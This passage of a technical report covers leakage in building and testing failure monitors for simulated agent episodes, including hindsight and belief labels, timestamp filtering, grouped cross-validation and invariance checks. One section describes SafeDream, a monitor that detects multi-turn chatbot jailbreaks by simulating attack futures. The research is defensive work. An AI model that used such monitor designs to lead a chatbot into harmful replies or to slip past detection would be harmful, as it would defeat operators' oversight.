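*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al.) recommends avoiding leakage in two stages. First, the people who collect the data tag each value with the information needed to decide later which targets it may help predict, most often a time stamp. The modeller then keeps a "learn-predict separation", in which each example includes only features that are legitimate for predicting its own target, and the training set includes only examples that are legitimate with respect to the test targets. For simulated episodes, each time stamp also needs a source, as the planted fault showed.

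This separation applies to the features but not to the labels. The developers need labels only to train and test the monitor, so they can use anything in the simulator to make them accurate, including the planted fault and the unlogged state of every server. The rollouts in the running example already do this, because they continue from the complete saved state.

Training a monitor on labels that depend on a hidden fault does not teach it to behave as if it could see the fault, as long as its inputs don't reveal the fault. Suppose that 1,000 episodes look identical in their first ten steps, and that 300 of them contain a token that is about to expire. Rollouts label those 300 "failure" and the other 700 "safe". Since the monitor's inputs are the same for all 1,000, it must give them all the same estimate. The usual training losses are minimised when that estimate is 30%, which is also the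 correct probability of failure given only the log.

### Labels in an industrial data set

TE-GvA, a data set of simulated incidents at a chemical plant, shows how labels can use hidden state and how hard it is to keep that state out of features. Mohammadi Ruzbahani (2026) built it in *Gather or Act?* to train decision rules that predict the cost of each possible response to an incident. Like the monitors in this report, these rules get their inputs and labels from one simulator, though they are not strictly monitors.

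In the typical incident, the readings from a group of sensors stop changing because either the network link has failed or the input/output module that digitises the readings has frozen. The readings look the same in both cases. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes and replacing the module about an hour. After the wrong repair, the plant keeps running on stale readings while it drifts towards a protective shutdown, or trip. Tracing the link takes two minutes and identifies the cause correctly 97% of the time. The defender has to decide whether to trace first or to act at once on the more likely cause.

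The data set contains 9,908 such decision points from 1,990 episodes, each with 4 to 35 candidate actions. At every decision point, the simulator saves its complete state, including the plant, the network, the queue of pending actions and the random number generators. For each candidate action, it restores that state, sets fresh random seeds, takes the action and continues for three hours under a fixed follow-up policy. It does this four times per candidate and records the average cost. All candidates face the same four sequences of random events, so differences between them reflect the actions more than luck. This reduced the variance of the differences to 14–22% of what unrelated random events would have given.

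Mohammadi Ruzbahani calls these averages hindsight labels, because every rollout takes place in the world with the true cause. They make investigation look pointless. The data set deducts 0.2 points for a trace, 2 for either repair and 100 for a trip. Suppose that a trace is always right, that the wrong repair always ends in a trip, and that the two causes, a failed link and a frozen module, are equally likely. Whichever the cause, making the right repair at once loses 2 points and tracing first loses 2.2. But a defender has to know the cause already to be sure of making the right repair. One who guesses "link" loses 2 points half the time and 102 the other half, or 52 on average.

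Belief labels charge for the guess. For each ambiguous episode, the simulator runs a twin with the other cause, the same random numbers and the same actions by the defender. It tries every candidate in both worlds, and the label weights the two costs by how likely each cause is given what the defender has observed:

belief label = P(true cause | evidence) × cost under the true cause + P(other cause | evidence) × cost under the other cause

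For the twins to look the same, the frozen module's fault has to start 1.8 seconds before the link's fault, because a failed link holds the previous reading while a frozen module holds the current one. Without that shift, 26% of the data summaries differed between the twins in one measured example.

Gathering evidence is the best choice far more often under belief labels than under hindsight labels. In the set with an ordinary mix of incidents, it is the best choice in 15.5% of ambiguous decisions under belief labels and 1.6% under hindsight labels. A "stress" set contains more of the difficult incidents, about half of them with no backup channel for the readings. Where there is no backup, the shares are 33.1% under belief labels and 1.8% under hindsight labels.

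Hindsight labels are still sound training targets. In the simplified example, the label for "repair the link" is 2 in half of the cases and 102 in the other half. A model restricted to the defender's evidence cannot tell these cases apart, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is 52, which is also the belief label. Mohammadi Ruzbahani proves that the best prediction always equals the belief label if the probabilities are correct and the twin is faithful. Belief labels only remove noise, reducing the variance by at least p(1 − p)(a − b)², where p is the probability of one cause and a and b are the expected costs under the two causes. In the example, this is 0.25 × 100², or 2,500.

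Reducing noise helped where the noise was large. Mohammadi Ruzbahani compared decision rules by regret, the cost of the chosen action minus the cost of the best one. On the stress set, a rule trained on belief labels had 11% less regret than the same rule trained on hindsight labels, and 27% less in ambiguous decisions without a backup channel. The two showed no clear difference on the ordinary mix.

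Labelling each case with the cause that the evidence favours keeps hidden state out of the labels, but it did worse than labelling with the true cause (hindsight labels). On the stress set, it raised regret by 0.59 points over hindsight labels when scored against belief labels (interval 0.18 to 0.97). When scored against hindsight labels, the increase was 0.42 points, but the interval included zero.

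### What the plant's defender may see

TE-GvA's features follow a rule with three time stamps per item of evidence. An item that arrives at time a, expires at time v and may be retracted at time r counts as evidence at decision time τ only if

a ≤ τ < min(v, r)

An alert, for instance, stays valid for ten minutes unless the system repeats it. Only the first half of the condition, a ≤ τ, prevents leakage. The expiry condition keeps decision rules from relying on stale evidence. Using an expired alert would not be leakage, because the defender has already seen it and could remember it. The probabilities behind the belief labels do use expired items.

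The stored data deliberately include items that a monitor would not have at run time. Each decision point comes with up to 256 items, including some from the 30 minutes before the decision and the two minutes after it, and about 72% of the stored entries are invalid at the moment of decision. A model that ignores the time stamps will therefore use information from after the decision. The learned rules in the paper use only valid items, and none of them has access to the true cause, the time the incident began or the time left before a trip. Including invalid items lets researchers test whether a model uses the time stamps correctly, but anyone who downloads the data has to do the filtering themselves.

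The main source of leakage was the records of the defender's own actions. Whenever the defender orders an action, the system adds receipts, such as "accepted", "running" and "succeeded", to the evidence log, alongside alerts and sensor summaries. A receipt from just after the decision reveals which action the defender in the recorded episode chose, and a tool result from the same two minutes can reveal what the action found. The program that builds the data set therefore deletes all receipts and results of actions ordered at or after the decision, and everything derived from them. It keeps receipts of earlier actions because the defender has those when it makes the decision.

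The time filter let through some items that no one could have seen yet. When the system refuses an action, it stamps the refusal with the time of the order but issues it only after the order has waited about five seconds in a queue. The refusal therefore passes the filter for any decision made during that wait. The program removes such items by checking when the simulated environment actually produced them.

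The log in the running example could easily have the same fault. Many logging systems write a request and its reply into one row, stamped with the time of the request. If the agent sends a request at step 10 and the reply arrives during step 12, a filter on that timestamp treats the reply as available at step 10. Storing each item's arrival time separately and filtering on that time fixes the problem.

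Mohammadi Ruzbahani ran automated checks on all the training and validation data. The checks found no receipts or results of the action taken at the decision, no items from later actions and no receipts without an action's identifier. The program could also rebuild the stored data exactly from the raw episodes. Such checks catch leaks that someone has already thought of, so they would not have caught the early time stamps until someone noticed that a refusal could carry a time before it existed.

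### Monitors that run their own simulations

A deployed monitor may have its own simulator, as in the chemical plant whose operators have time for eight rollouts before they must act. Features from these rollouts are fair to use as long as the rollouts start from observable evidence and their random draws are independent of the draws that determined the label.

Fresh random numbers do not satisfy the first condition. Suppose that 30% of jobs have a token that is about to expire, that all of these fail and all others succeed, and that the first ten steps look the same either way. If the developers start the feature's eight rollouts from the saved state, each rollout contains the real token. All eight fail for jobs with an expiring token and none fail for the rest, which gives an AUROC of 1. A live monitor has no saved state, so it has to rebuild the servers from the log and guess the token's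 lifetime. Each of its rollouts then has a 30% chance of failing whatever the true token is, and the AUROC is 0.5. The number of failed rollouts would usually be between one and four, values that never occurred in training. The developers can avoid this by making the training features with the same rebuilding step that the live monitor will use.

The monitor in *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) meets both conditions. It is designed to detect jailbreaks in which a user leads a chatbot towards harmful content over several messages. Before each reply, a fixed language model processes the conversation so far, and the monitor compresses the model's internal activity into 69 numbers. A much smaller network predicts how these numbers will change with the user's next message, and another converts them into a risk score that accumulates from turn to turn.

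When the accumulated risk is high but not conclusive, SafeDream simulates sixteen possible futures from the current state, each three turns long. Eight use messages drawn at random from known attacks, and the other eight use harmless messages. If the risk rises much more in the attack futures than in the harmless ones, SafeDream raises an alarm. The simulation adds less than a tenth of a second.

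The labels come from three other classifiers that judged the chatbot's actual replies. Each label marks the first reply that at least two of them classified as harmful. The imagined futures contain neither those replies nor the user's real next messages. The imagined messages come from the training data. If that data included the test conversations, it could reintroduce their later turns. On three benchmarks, Yan and colleagues report alarms an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the chatbot complied, with false alarms in 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations.

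*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study of tools for explaining language models, set a stricter limit on what the predictor could use. An AI agent predicted whether a certain edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. One such edit renamed two parameters in a piece of code that the model had misread. The researchers then made the edit, sampled new responses and counted how often the behaviour occurred. They labelled a claim that the edit matters as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed by at most 15. The agent could use tools that read the model's internal activity, but it could not change the prompt or the activity, because it could then approximate the experiment that had produced the label.

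Such an experiment would have met both conditions above, because anyone with access to the model can edit a prompt, and new responses involve new random draws. But Karvonen and colleagues wanted to find out whether the tools explain behaviour, and an agent that reruns the experiment needs no explanation. They say that success on their test has no direct use, since someone with the model could try the edit. When the agent couldn't rerun the experiment, none of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone.

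Whether a monitor may rerun the experiment therefore depends on the purpose of its test. Operators want a correct alarm and need not care how the monitor produced it. But if the developers compute both the label and the feature with the same simulator, even with independent draws, the test measures the simulator's consistency with itself. Suppose the simulator leaves out network congestion, which causes a third of real failures. The rollouts for the label and the feature will both miss those failures, so the omission will not lower the score. Labels from recorded outcomes, like the replies in SafeDream's benchmarks, do not share the simulator's omissions.

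### When the dropped feature carried real signal

Developers often object that the dropped columns were informative. The objection is right about the signal, but the live monitor was never going to have those columns, so dropping them lowers the test score without making the deployed monitor any worse. What the developers can do is look for something observable that carries part of the same information:

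| Dropped feature | Possible substitute |
|---|---|
| Token's remaining lifetime | Expiry time in the credential service's reply, if the live log keeps it |
| Type of planted fault | Early symptoms, such as repeated logins or slower replies |
| Progress | Share of the agent's own written plan that it has completed |
| Scenario's failure rate | Failure rate of earlier live jobs of the same kind |
| Share of failed rollouts | Rollouts from a state rebuilt from the log |

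Sometimes the substitute requires a change to the live system, such as logging a field that the company used to discard. This change may be the most valuable result of the exercise, since the developers have learned from the leaked column which measurement is worth collecting. The simulator then has to produce the new field in the same form as the live system, with the same delays and gaps.

There is little direct evidence on how much accuracy substitutes can recover. *Split the Labor* (2026) reports an audit of a prediction system whose inputs came from snapshots of what was known on each date. The snapshots ruled out values from the future, but two features were still too close in meaning to the answer. The audit compared models by AUPRC, which rewards finding positive cases with few false alarms. Guessing would score 0.185. A model without the two features scored 0.833 and another model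 with them scored 0.805, so strong performance was possible without them. But the models differed in design and in their other inputs, so the comparison doesn't show how much removing the two features would lower the score. Adding a block of twelve features, including those two, to the first model raised its score from 0.833 to 0.921, but the audit could not determine how much of that gain came from the two suspect features.

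## Splitting the data by scenario with grouped cross-validation

The features that remain after the clean-up can still identify the scenario. In the running example, the monitor still uses the task instruction, which is the same in all 20 episodes of a scenario. Grouped cross-validation prevents the example leakage that this would otherwise allow.

### A lookup table that scores 100%

Suppose that 50 of the 100 scenarios always end in failure and the other 50 never do. Instead of training a model, the developers store the task instruction and label of each training episode in a table. To judge a test episode, they look up its instruction and copy the label. If the instruction isn't in the table, they toss a coin.

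Under ordinary five-fold cross-validation, each of a test episode's 19 siblings (the other episodes of its scenario) has about a 20% chance of landing in the same fold, so on average about 15 are in the training set. The lookup fails only if all 19 are in the test fold, which has a probability of about 0.2¹⁹, or 5 in 100 trillion. The table therefore labels all 2,000 episodes correctly. If the developers hold out whole scenarios instead, none of the test instructions are in the table, and the coin gets 50% right, which is also how accurate the table would be on a new job.

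Deleting the instruction may not help, because columns that seem harmless individually can together identify a scenario. In *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026), the port, berth and mooring date nearly determine a ship's turnaround time, and under a random split, 97% of the test rows shared all three with a training row. The paper adds that such columns may be missing from the final data file, which makes the problem easy to overlook.

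A quick check is to calculate the share of test examples that share a group with at least one training example. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of hardware photographs with many near-duplicates, calls this the leakage rate. The rate is 0.75 for a random split of those photographs and 0 for a grouped split. In the running example, a random split would have a rate of 1.

### The procedure

1. Assign a group to each example, such as its scenario.
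2. Deal whole groups into folds. With 100 scenarios and five folds, each fold gets 20 scenarios, or 400 episodes.
3. For each fold in turn, fit everything on the other four. This includes scaling, filling in missing values, selecting features, training the model and choosing the alarm threshold.
4. Apply the result, unchanged, to the held-out scenarios and save the predictions.
5. Compute the score from the saved predictions, and its uncertainty by resampling groups.

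The Python library scikit-learn implements the second step as *sklearn.model_selection.GroupKFold*, which puts each group in the test set exactly once and needs at least as many groups as folds.

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) illustrates the third step by keeping all prefixes of a task in one fold and scaling the features with averages and spreads from the training folds only. *Tri-Info* (2026), a method for predicting robot failures, splits whole robot runs before cutting them into windows, but it fits one compression step on all the runs, including the test runs. That step uses no outcome labels, so the effect may be small, but a live monitor would have to omit the step or refit it on unlabelled runs from its new setting.

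### Selecting features before splitting

Selecting features before the split can make pure noise look predictive. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with made-up results for a teaching example with 60 examples, 10,000 random features and labels unrelated to any of them. If the developers pick the features that best match all 60 labels and then cross-validate a classifier on those features, the classifier gets 56 of 60 right (93.3%). If they repeat the selection inside each training fold, it gets 31 right (51.7%).

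A rough calculation suggests that the effect size is realistic. Among 10,000 random features, about 15 will have a correlation of at least 0.4 in absolute value with 60 random labels. Feature selection picks those 15 using all the labels, including the test labels, so the chance correlations also hold in the test folds. A classifier that combines these features will therefore be right most of the time.

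Grouping the folds by scenario doesn't prevent leakage from feature selection. If the developers turn the task instructions into thousands of word counts and use all 100 scenarios to choose the most predictive ones, the labels of the held-out scenarios influence which features the monitor uses.

### How much 2,000 episodes are worth

Episodes of the same scenario partly repeat each other, so 2,000 of them carry less information than 2,000 independent ones. Baygin and colleagues give the usual approximation for groups of similar size:

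effective sample size ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the number of examples, m the number per group, and ρ the correlation within a group. For the uncertainty of an accuracy figure, the relevant correlation is between the monitor being right on one episode and being right on another of the same scenario. With a correlation of 0.5, the running example gives

2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 2,000 / 10.5 ≈ 190

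If the monitor is right 80% of the time, treating the episodes as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. With 190 effective examples, the margin is 5.7 points.

Running ten times as many episodes of the same scenarios, or 200 per scenario, would raise the effective sample size only from 190 to 199, and no number of episodes could raise it above 200. Writing another 100 scenarios and running each 20 times would double it from 190 to 380. The correlation is rarely known, so Baygin and colleagues recommend using the number of groups as the main measure of sample size.

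The developers can avoid estimating the correlation by bootstrapping over groups. They draw 100 scenarios at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, take all the held-out predictions for each one drawn, and recompute the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives a confidence interval. The spread of scores across the five folds can't replace this interval, because the five models share most of their training data.

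When scenarios differ in their number of episodes, the developers also have to decide how to average accuracy. Pooling all episodes gives more weight to scenarios with more episodes, while computing accuracy for each scenario and then averaging weights all scenarios equally.

### Choosing the group

The right group depends on what will be new when the monitor is in use. In the running example that is the job, so the group is at least the scenario. Simulated data can be related in several other ways:

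| Related examples | What they share | Group by |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes of one episode, such as steps 5, 10 and 15 | Part of the log, and the ending | Episode |
| Rollouts from one saved state | Everything before the save | Saved state |
| Episodes with the same random seed | Random events, such as an outage at step 12 | Seed |
| Paired counterfactual episodes | Everything except one changed condition | Pair |
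| Scenarios from one template | Structure, wording and often the planted fault | Template |

Grouping by scenario usually keeps related prefixes, rollouts and pairs on the same side of the split, since these rarely cross from one scenario to another. Pairs are unusual because splitting them can lower the score. A lookup that finds an episode's twin copies the wrong label if the changed condition reversed the outcome. This could happen in the chemical-plant data set TE-GvA, where paired episodes look the same but have different causes.

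The split needs to account for templates if the developers want to claim that the monitor works on new kinds of job. Suppose they wrote ten templates and made ten scenarios from each by changing the server names. Holding out individual scenarios would then test only whether the monitor works with new server names. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language agents, uses separate test sets for new scenarios from familiar families, unfamiliar families and unfamiliar structures, with 350 scenarios in total. Testing seven models with three prompts and two settings produces 14,700 scored records, but the paper warns that repeated tests of a scenario do not count as independent scenarios.

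Some groups come from how the data was produced. Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 28,568 programs that coordinate several language-model agents in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*. Automatic searches had produced most of the programs by editing earlier ones, so the researchers kept the programs from each search together. They also removed search identifiers, round numbers and file paths, which could have revealed a program's place in its search.

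However the episodes are grouped, the splits still share something. *AffectSim* (2026), a simulated test of how well robots recognise people's emotions, keeps all variants of one actor's performance in the same split, but its 57 scenes appear in every split. Its scores therefore apply only to new actors in scenes that also appear in the training data.

### When groups overlap

An episode can belong to two groups at once, for example a scenario and a seed. To keep both groups together, the developers start with each episode in its own set and join two sets whenever an episode in one shares a scenario or a seed with an episode in the other. If episode A shares a scenario with B, and B shares a seed with C, then all three end up in one set, even if A and C share neither. The final sets serve as the groups for cross-validation.

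The groups may all merge into one that no one can split. If the developers ran every scenario with seeds 1 to 20, each seed links all 100 scenarios, so all 2,000 episodes belong to the same group.

Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, measured this effect in six collections of instructional text. They linked passages with nearly identical wording, passages from the same document, or both. In a collection of government-service documents, the largest linked set held 1.3% of the passages using only the first kind of link, 1.6% using only the second, and 98.8% using both together. In a collection of repair guides, it grew from under 0.2% to 41.6%. In the other four, it stayed below 14%. Zheng and Xu already knew about the repair guides when they chose the collections, so two out of six is not an estimate of how often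 this happens.

They also report an effective number of sets, 1 / Σp², where p is each set's share of the data. This number is 100 for a hundred scenarios of equal size and 1.02 for the government documents with both kinds of link. Anyone who merges groups should calculate it before splitting, along with the share of the largest set, because that whole set has to fit into one fold.

If the sets are too large, the developers may have to ignore one kind of link. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), which evaluates an agent that converts databases from one system to another, reports an example with 1,833 pairs of source and target features. Grouping by both target and documentation family joined 96% of the pairs into one set, while grouping by target alone gave 664 sets, the largest with 51 pairs. Under the original split, 72% of the test cases had a target that also appeared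 in the training data. Grouping by target reduced this to zero, but 88 of the 113 documentation families in the test set still appeared in training.

For the grid of scenarios and seeds, the developers could train on 80 scenarios with seeds 1 to 16 and test on the other 20 with seeds 17 to 20. The training and test sets would then share no scenarios or seeds, but they would contain only 1,280 and 80 episodes, leaving 640 unused. Rerunning the simulator with a different seed for every episode usually takes fewer resources and removes the overlap in seeds.

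### Stratified, leave-one-group-out and nested versions

| Version | What it adds | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified grouped | Similar shares of failures in each fold | Failures are rare or concentrated in a few scenarios |
| Leave-one-group-out | One fold per group | There are few groups, or each one's result matters |
| Nested grouped | A second, inner round of grouped splits for making choices | The developers use the data to choose features, settings or thresholds |

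Stratification must keep all episodes from a scenario in the same fold. If only four scenarios produce failures, at least one of five folds will contain no failures, so the developers have to use fewer folds or write more scenarios that produce them.

Leave-one-group-out cross-validation trains on as much data as possible and gives a separate result for each group. This is useful when, for example, the episodes come from three simulated plants and the monitor is meant for a fourth. Three results are too few to show how much plants vary in general, but they can show that the monitor fails at one plant, which a single average would hide.

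This version can also produce an extreme case of the problem Perlich describes, in which holding out failures lowers their share of the training set. Suppose again that 50 scenarios always fail and 50 never do. If the developers leave out a failing scenario, 49 of the remaining 99 fail, compared with 50 if they leave out a safe one. A monitor that learned nothing and always predicted the failure rate in its training set would therefore score every failing episode slightly lower than every safe one, for an AUROC of 0.

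Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, found that ordinary models have this problem too. On random data, where the AUROC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests were much less affected, at 0.48. To correct this, they remove one random training example with the opposite label to the held-out one, so that every training set has the same class balance. On 49 public data sets, this raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. For a monitor, the equivalent is to remove one scenario with the opposite label. Using five folds, each with ten failing and ten safe scenarios, would also solve the problem.

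Nested cross-validation is for developers who use the data to make choices. Suppose they compare 50 versions of a monitor on the same 200 independent test cases, and each version has a true accuracy of 86%. Baygin and colleagues calculate that the best of the 50 would score 91.2% on average if their errors were independent. In nested cross-validation, the developers split the training folds into inner folds and use only those to choose a version. They then refit that version on all the training folds and score it once on the outer fold.

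The inner folds need to be grouped by scenario as well. Otherwise, a setting that lets the monitor memorise scenarios will look best in the inner comparison, and the developers will choose it. The outer score will still be fair, but it will be for a badly chosen monitor.

The main drawback of nested cross-validation is computing time. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate settings, it takes 505 model fits instead of five. Developers don't need nesting if they fixed every choice in advance or have a large test set they have never looked at.

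### Random and grouped scores on drone signals

Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, explains when a model can memorise its groups. The data are radio recordings of drones, cut into short segments, and the task is to identify the type of drone. Each recording has its own background noise, which acts as a signature. Shulman models a segment as

x = m + ν + ε

where m depends on the type of drone, ν is the recording's signature and ε is random noise. With 20 features, the two types of drone differ on only one, and the signature affects the other 19. The signature says nothing about the type of drone in a new recording. But under a random split, a model only has to learn which signature goes with which type.

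By a theorem of Thomas Cover, the chance that a linear rule can perfectly separate N randomly labelled recordings into two classes using p signature features equals the chance of getting at most p − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 19 features, a perfect rule always exists for up to 19 recordings. The chance is 50% for 38 recordings and about 1 in 2,000 for 64. Shulman therefore advises against trusting any claim to identify drones when the number of recordings is no larger than the number of features. By the same reasoning, if the developers in the running example turn each task instruction into 300 numbers, a linear model can memorise the labels of all 100 scenarios.

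Shulman simulated 16 recordings, eight of each type, and trained random forests on them. No model could exceed an accuracy of about 0.65 on a new recording:

| Strength of the signature | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, whole recordings held out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.628 | 0.617 |
| 0.5 | 0.735 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.903 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.515 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.497 |

As the signature gets stronger, the random-split score rises and the grouped score falls. The grouped score drops to 0.5, well below the achievable 0.65, because the model relies on signatures and never learns the one useful feature. With 64 recordings and a signature strength of 2, the random split still gave 0.972. Random forests can memorise recordings that no linear rule could separate.

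On DroneRF, a public data set, Shulman compared two types of drone with four recordings each. Macro-F1, which weights both types equally and is about 0.5 for guessing, fell from 0.74 with a random split to 0.46 with whole recordings held out. Two receivers had captured different halves of the radio band at the same time, so Shulman merged their files into one recording. Merging made almost no difference in a separate comparison, where grouping by file gave 0.527 and grouping by merged recording gave 0.524.

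The published interval for the 0.46 score, 0.44 to 0.47, is much too narrow because it comes from resampling segments, when there are only eight recordings. Leaving out one recording also leaves three of its type and four of the other for training, which may have pushed the score below 0.5 in the way Austin and colleagues describe. The random-split score is clearly inflated, but eight recordings are too few to tell whether the model has learned anything useful.

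### A smaller effect in quadrotor flights

Sharing recordings does not always have such a large effect. In *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, Shulman (2026) trained neural networks to predict the path of a 27-gram quadrotor, using short windows cut from flight recordings. One version was trained on 16,000 windows, none of them from the 26 test flights. For the other version, Shulman replaced 4,000 of those windows with windows from the test flights. Shulman trained both versions with 20 new random seeds and fixed the analysis beforehand.

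The average error in predicted position after one second was 0.299 m without the test flights and 0.262 m with them, a reduction of 12.1%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.0735 m lower to 0.0011 m higher. Shulman had decided in advance to count the effect as confirmed only if the reduction was at least 10% and the whole interval was below zero, so the effect was not confirmed. The intervals for half a second and two seconds excluded zero, but these were secondary measures.

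This was a strong test, since about 90% of the replacement windows overlapped with a stretch of flight used for scoring. The effect was probably smaller than for the drone signals, where all segments of a recording share a label and recognising the recording reveals it. Here each window has its own answer, so recognising the flight doesn't reveal where the quadrotor goes next.

The interval accounts for variation across both flights and seeds. Treating the 520 combinations as independent would have made it narrower. An earlier exploratory version of the experiment showed a large effect, but its two training sets were not comparable and its validation data could include test flights.

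### What a grouped split misses

A grouped split cannot detect feature leakage, as shown earlier by the count of eight rollouts that includes the labelled one. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (Elsharkawy, 2026) shows a related weakness. Elsharkawy trained models to rank changes to cloud access permissions by how urgently a security analyst should review them. The 534 observations come from 96 lineages, each a set of related versions of a policy. Elsharkawy kept each lineage in one fold, which also kept matched pairs together, and removed 52 fields such as identifiers and time stamps.

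The model that used only the policy had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the correct priorities. Adding information about the environment and the user's behaviour raised this to 0.97. But the correct priorities come from a fixed formula based partly on how broad the permissions are and how unusual the login is. The model's inputs measure much the same things, so the 0.97 mainly shows that it can recover the formula. Grouping the data differently wouldn't change this, because the formula is the same in every fold. The observations also use only 12 patterns of behaviour, and grouping by lineage still allows the same pattern to appear in both the training and test data. As Elsharkawy acknowledges, the study doesn't test new patterns.

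A grouped score is also very noisy when there are few groups. In Shulman's drone simulation, the average grouped accuracy over ten simulated data sets had a margin of ±0.134 with two recordings per type and ±0.030 with 32. The score from a single data set would vary more than these averages. Sometimes a grouped split is impossible. DroneRF has only one recording without a drone, so any test of whether a drone is present must either use that recording in both the training and test sets or leave it out of one of them.

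A grouped score can be too low for a monitor that will only watch the same 100 jobs, because those jobs' past failure rates are then legitimate evidence. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), adding everything an agent did in its current attempt to a predictor based on earlier attempts at the same task raised the AUROC by only 0.029, which suggests that such evidence can be strong. For repeated jobs, the developers should train on earlier episodes of each scenario and test on later ones. If the monitor will also meet new jobs, they should calculate a grouped score as well and report the two separately.

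The same paper shows that even a good score on new scenarios may reflect only how hard each task is. One predictor reached an AUROC of 0.77 when attempts at different tasks were pooled, but stayed below 0.58 among attempts at the same task. A monitor could get a similar result on unfamiliar jobs by recognising difficult instructions and ignoring what the agent does. Developers can check for this by computing the AUROC within each held-out scenario that has both failed and safe episodes.

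## Testing that the monitor reads only observable evidence

Sorting features by hand works only if someone reads the code correctly, and grouped cross-validation does not reveal a leaked column. Developers can check their work by changing something the monitor should not depend on and confirming that its inputs and scores stay the same. The first two tests below need only saved files, while the next two need the simulator. We can try them on the earlier eight-rollout count, the number of failures among the eight rollouts from step 10. The label is the outcome of the first rollout unless stated otherwise.

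### Replay from the deployment log

The developers take a sample of held-out episodes and export only what the live logging system would have recorded by step 10. They copy the export to a machine with no access to the simulator or its files, run the feature code there, and compare the results with the values in the training table. The monitor passes if every feature matches its value in the table for every sampled episode.

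Replay catches features that need something the live system lacks. The eight-rollout count fails immediately because the export contains no rollouts. The type of planted fault also fails, but only if the sample includes episodes with a fault. If the code fills in a zero when it can't find the fault, and zero also means "no planted fault", the replayed value will match the original in every fault-free episode.

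The export has to stop at step 10. If it contained the whole finished episode, the code could recompute the progress feature (current step divided by total steps) exactly, and the test would pass. The test would also pass if the simulator's logs included a debugging field that real servers never write. The developers should therefore first compare the fields in the export with those in a log from a live job.

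If the live system will use a different program to compute the features, the replay should use that program too. Small rounding differences are then harmless, but larger differences need fixing even if they are unrelated to leakage, because the monitor would get different inputs in live use than in training.

### Changing the held-out labels

A replay misses some leaks because the deployed monitor will also have the leaking feature. Suppose the monitor looks up the past failure rate for each type of job in a stored table. The table will exist in deployment, so the replay gives identical values. But if the developers computed the table from all 2,000 episodes, its failure rates partly reflect the labels of the test episodes.

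Label invariance is a check for features that use a held-out example's own label. It comes from *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which measured how well a model can learn to answer questions about images from the text alone. Some of the paper's features are statistics of the correct answers, such as the average size of a type of object. These are legitimate because they are computed from the training questions. The paper excludes any feature that uses a held-out question's own correct answer to look something up. To detect such features, it recommends permuting the held-out labels and checking that every held-out feature value stays the same.

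The developers save the feature values of one held-out fold, change that fold's labels, rerun all the feature code and compare the new values with the saved ones. They leave the training labels alone, because statistics from the training folds are allowed to depend on them. If they change the labels by random permutation and 20% of the episodes are failures, about 68% of the episodes keep their label. The permutation also leaves the fold's failure rate unchanged, so a feature based on that rate would pass the test. A stricter version sets all the held-out labels to "failure", then all of them to "safe", and requires the same feature values both times.

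The eight-rollout count passes this test if developers change only the stored label column, because the code computes the count from the rollout records and never reads that column. It fails if they instead reverse the recorded outcome of the first rollout and recompute both the label and the count, because the count then changes by one in every episode. With the running example's original label, "at least four of the eight failed", reversing the label through the rollouts always changes the count. Developers should therefore trace each label back to the earliest record it depends on and change that record.

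Even then, the test says nothing about hidden state. A column that records the planted fault stays the same whatever happens to the labels.

### Changing hidden state and the future

The next test changes everything except what the monitor may observe. For each held-out episode, the developers keep the log up to step 10 and change the planted fault, the token's lifetime, the unlogged state of the servers, the random numbers for the rollouts and the log from step 11 onwards. They then rerun the rollouts, the feature code and the monitor. The test passes only if all features and scores are the same as before.

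Testers should change the fault in the state saved at step 10 instead of restarting the episode with a different fault, which could produce different symptoms in the first ten steps. The edited episode doesn't have to be realistic, because the edit can't affect a monitor that depends only on the log.

The eight-rollout count fails the test because new random numbers alone change it in about 78% of episodes, if each rollout has a 30% chance of failure. The chance of no change in ten episodes is about 1 in 5 million. However, if the developers reuse the old random numbers and change only the later log entries, the count stays the same and they miss the leak.

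This test is a version of non-interference, a property from computer security. A program has this property if its public outputs don't depend on its secret inputs, so two runs with the same public inputs must give the same public outputs. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) cites a 1982 paper by Goguen and Meseguer for the concept and extends it to machine learning. Its example is a writing assistant that must not use documents its users have no right to see. For a monitor, the log up to step 10 is public, and the hidden state and the future are secret. The condition is

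M(x, h, r) = M(x, h′, r) for all h and h′

where M is the monitor together with its feature code, x is the observed log, h and h′ are two versions of everything it may not observe, and r is the random numbers it uses.

A test can try only some values of h and h′. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, applies the same idea to trading systems, where the secret is future market data. Fonseca proves that if when one item becomes available may depend on the values of others, no program can decide for every possible pipeline whether it is free of such leaks. A difference between two runs proves a leak, but matching runs rule out leaks only for the data and times tested. A two-run test of the kind used in practice missed 18 of 33 planted leaks. Processing the data in differently sized pieces and comparing the results missed all 33. A static checker, which analyses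 the program without running it, missed none. The checker works only when availability times don't depend on data values, and it rejects some pipelines that have no leaks.

### Altering the future and deleting it

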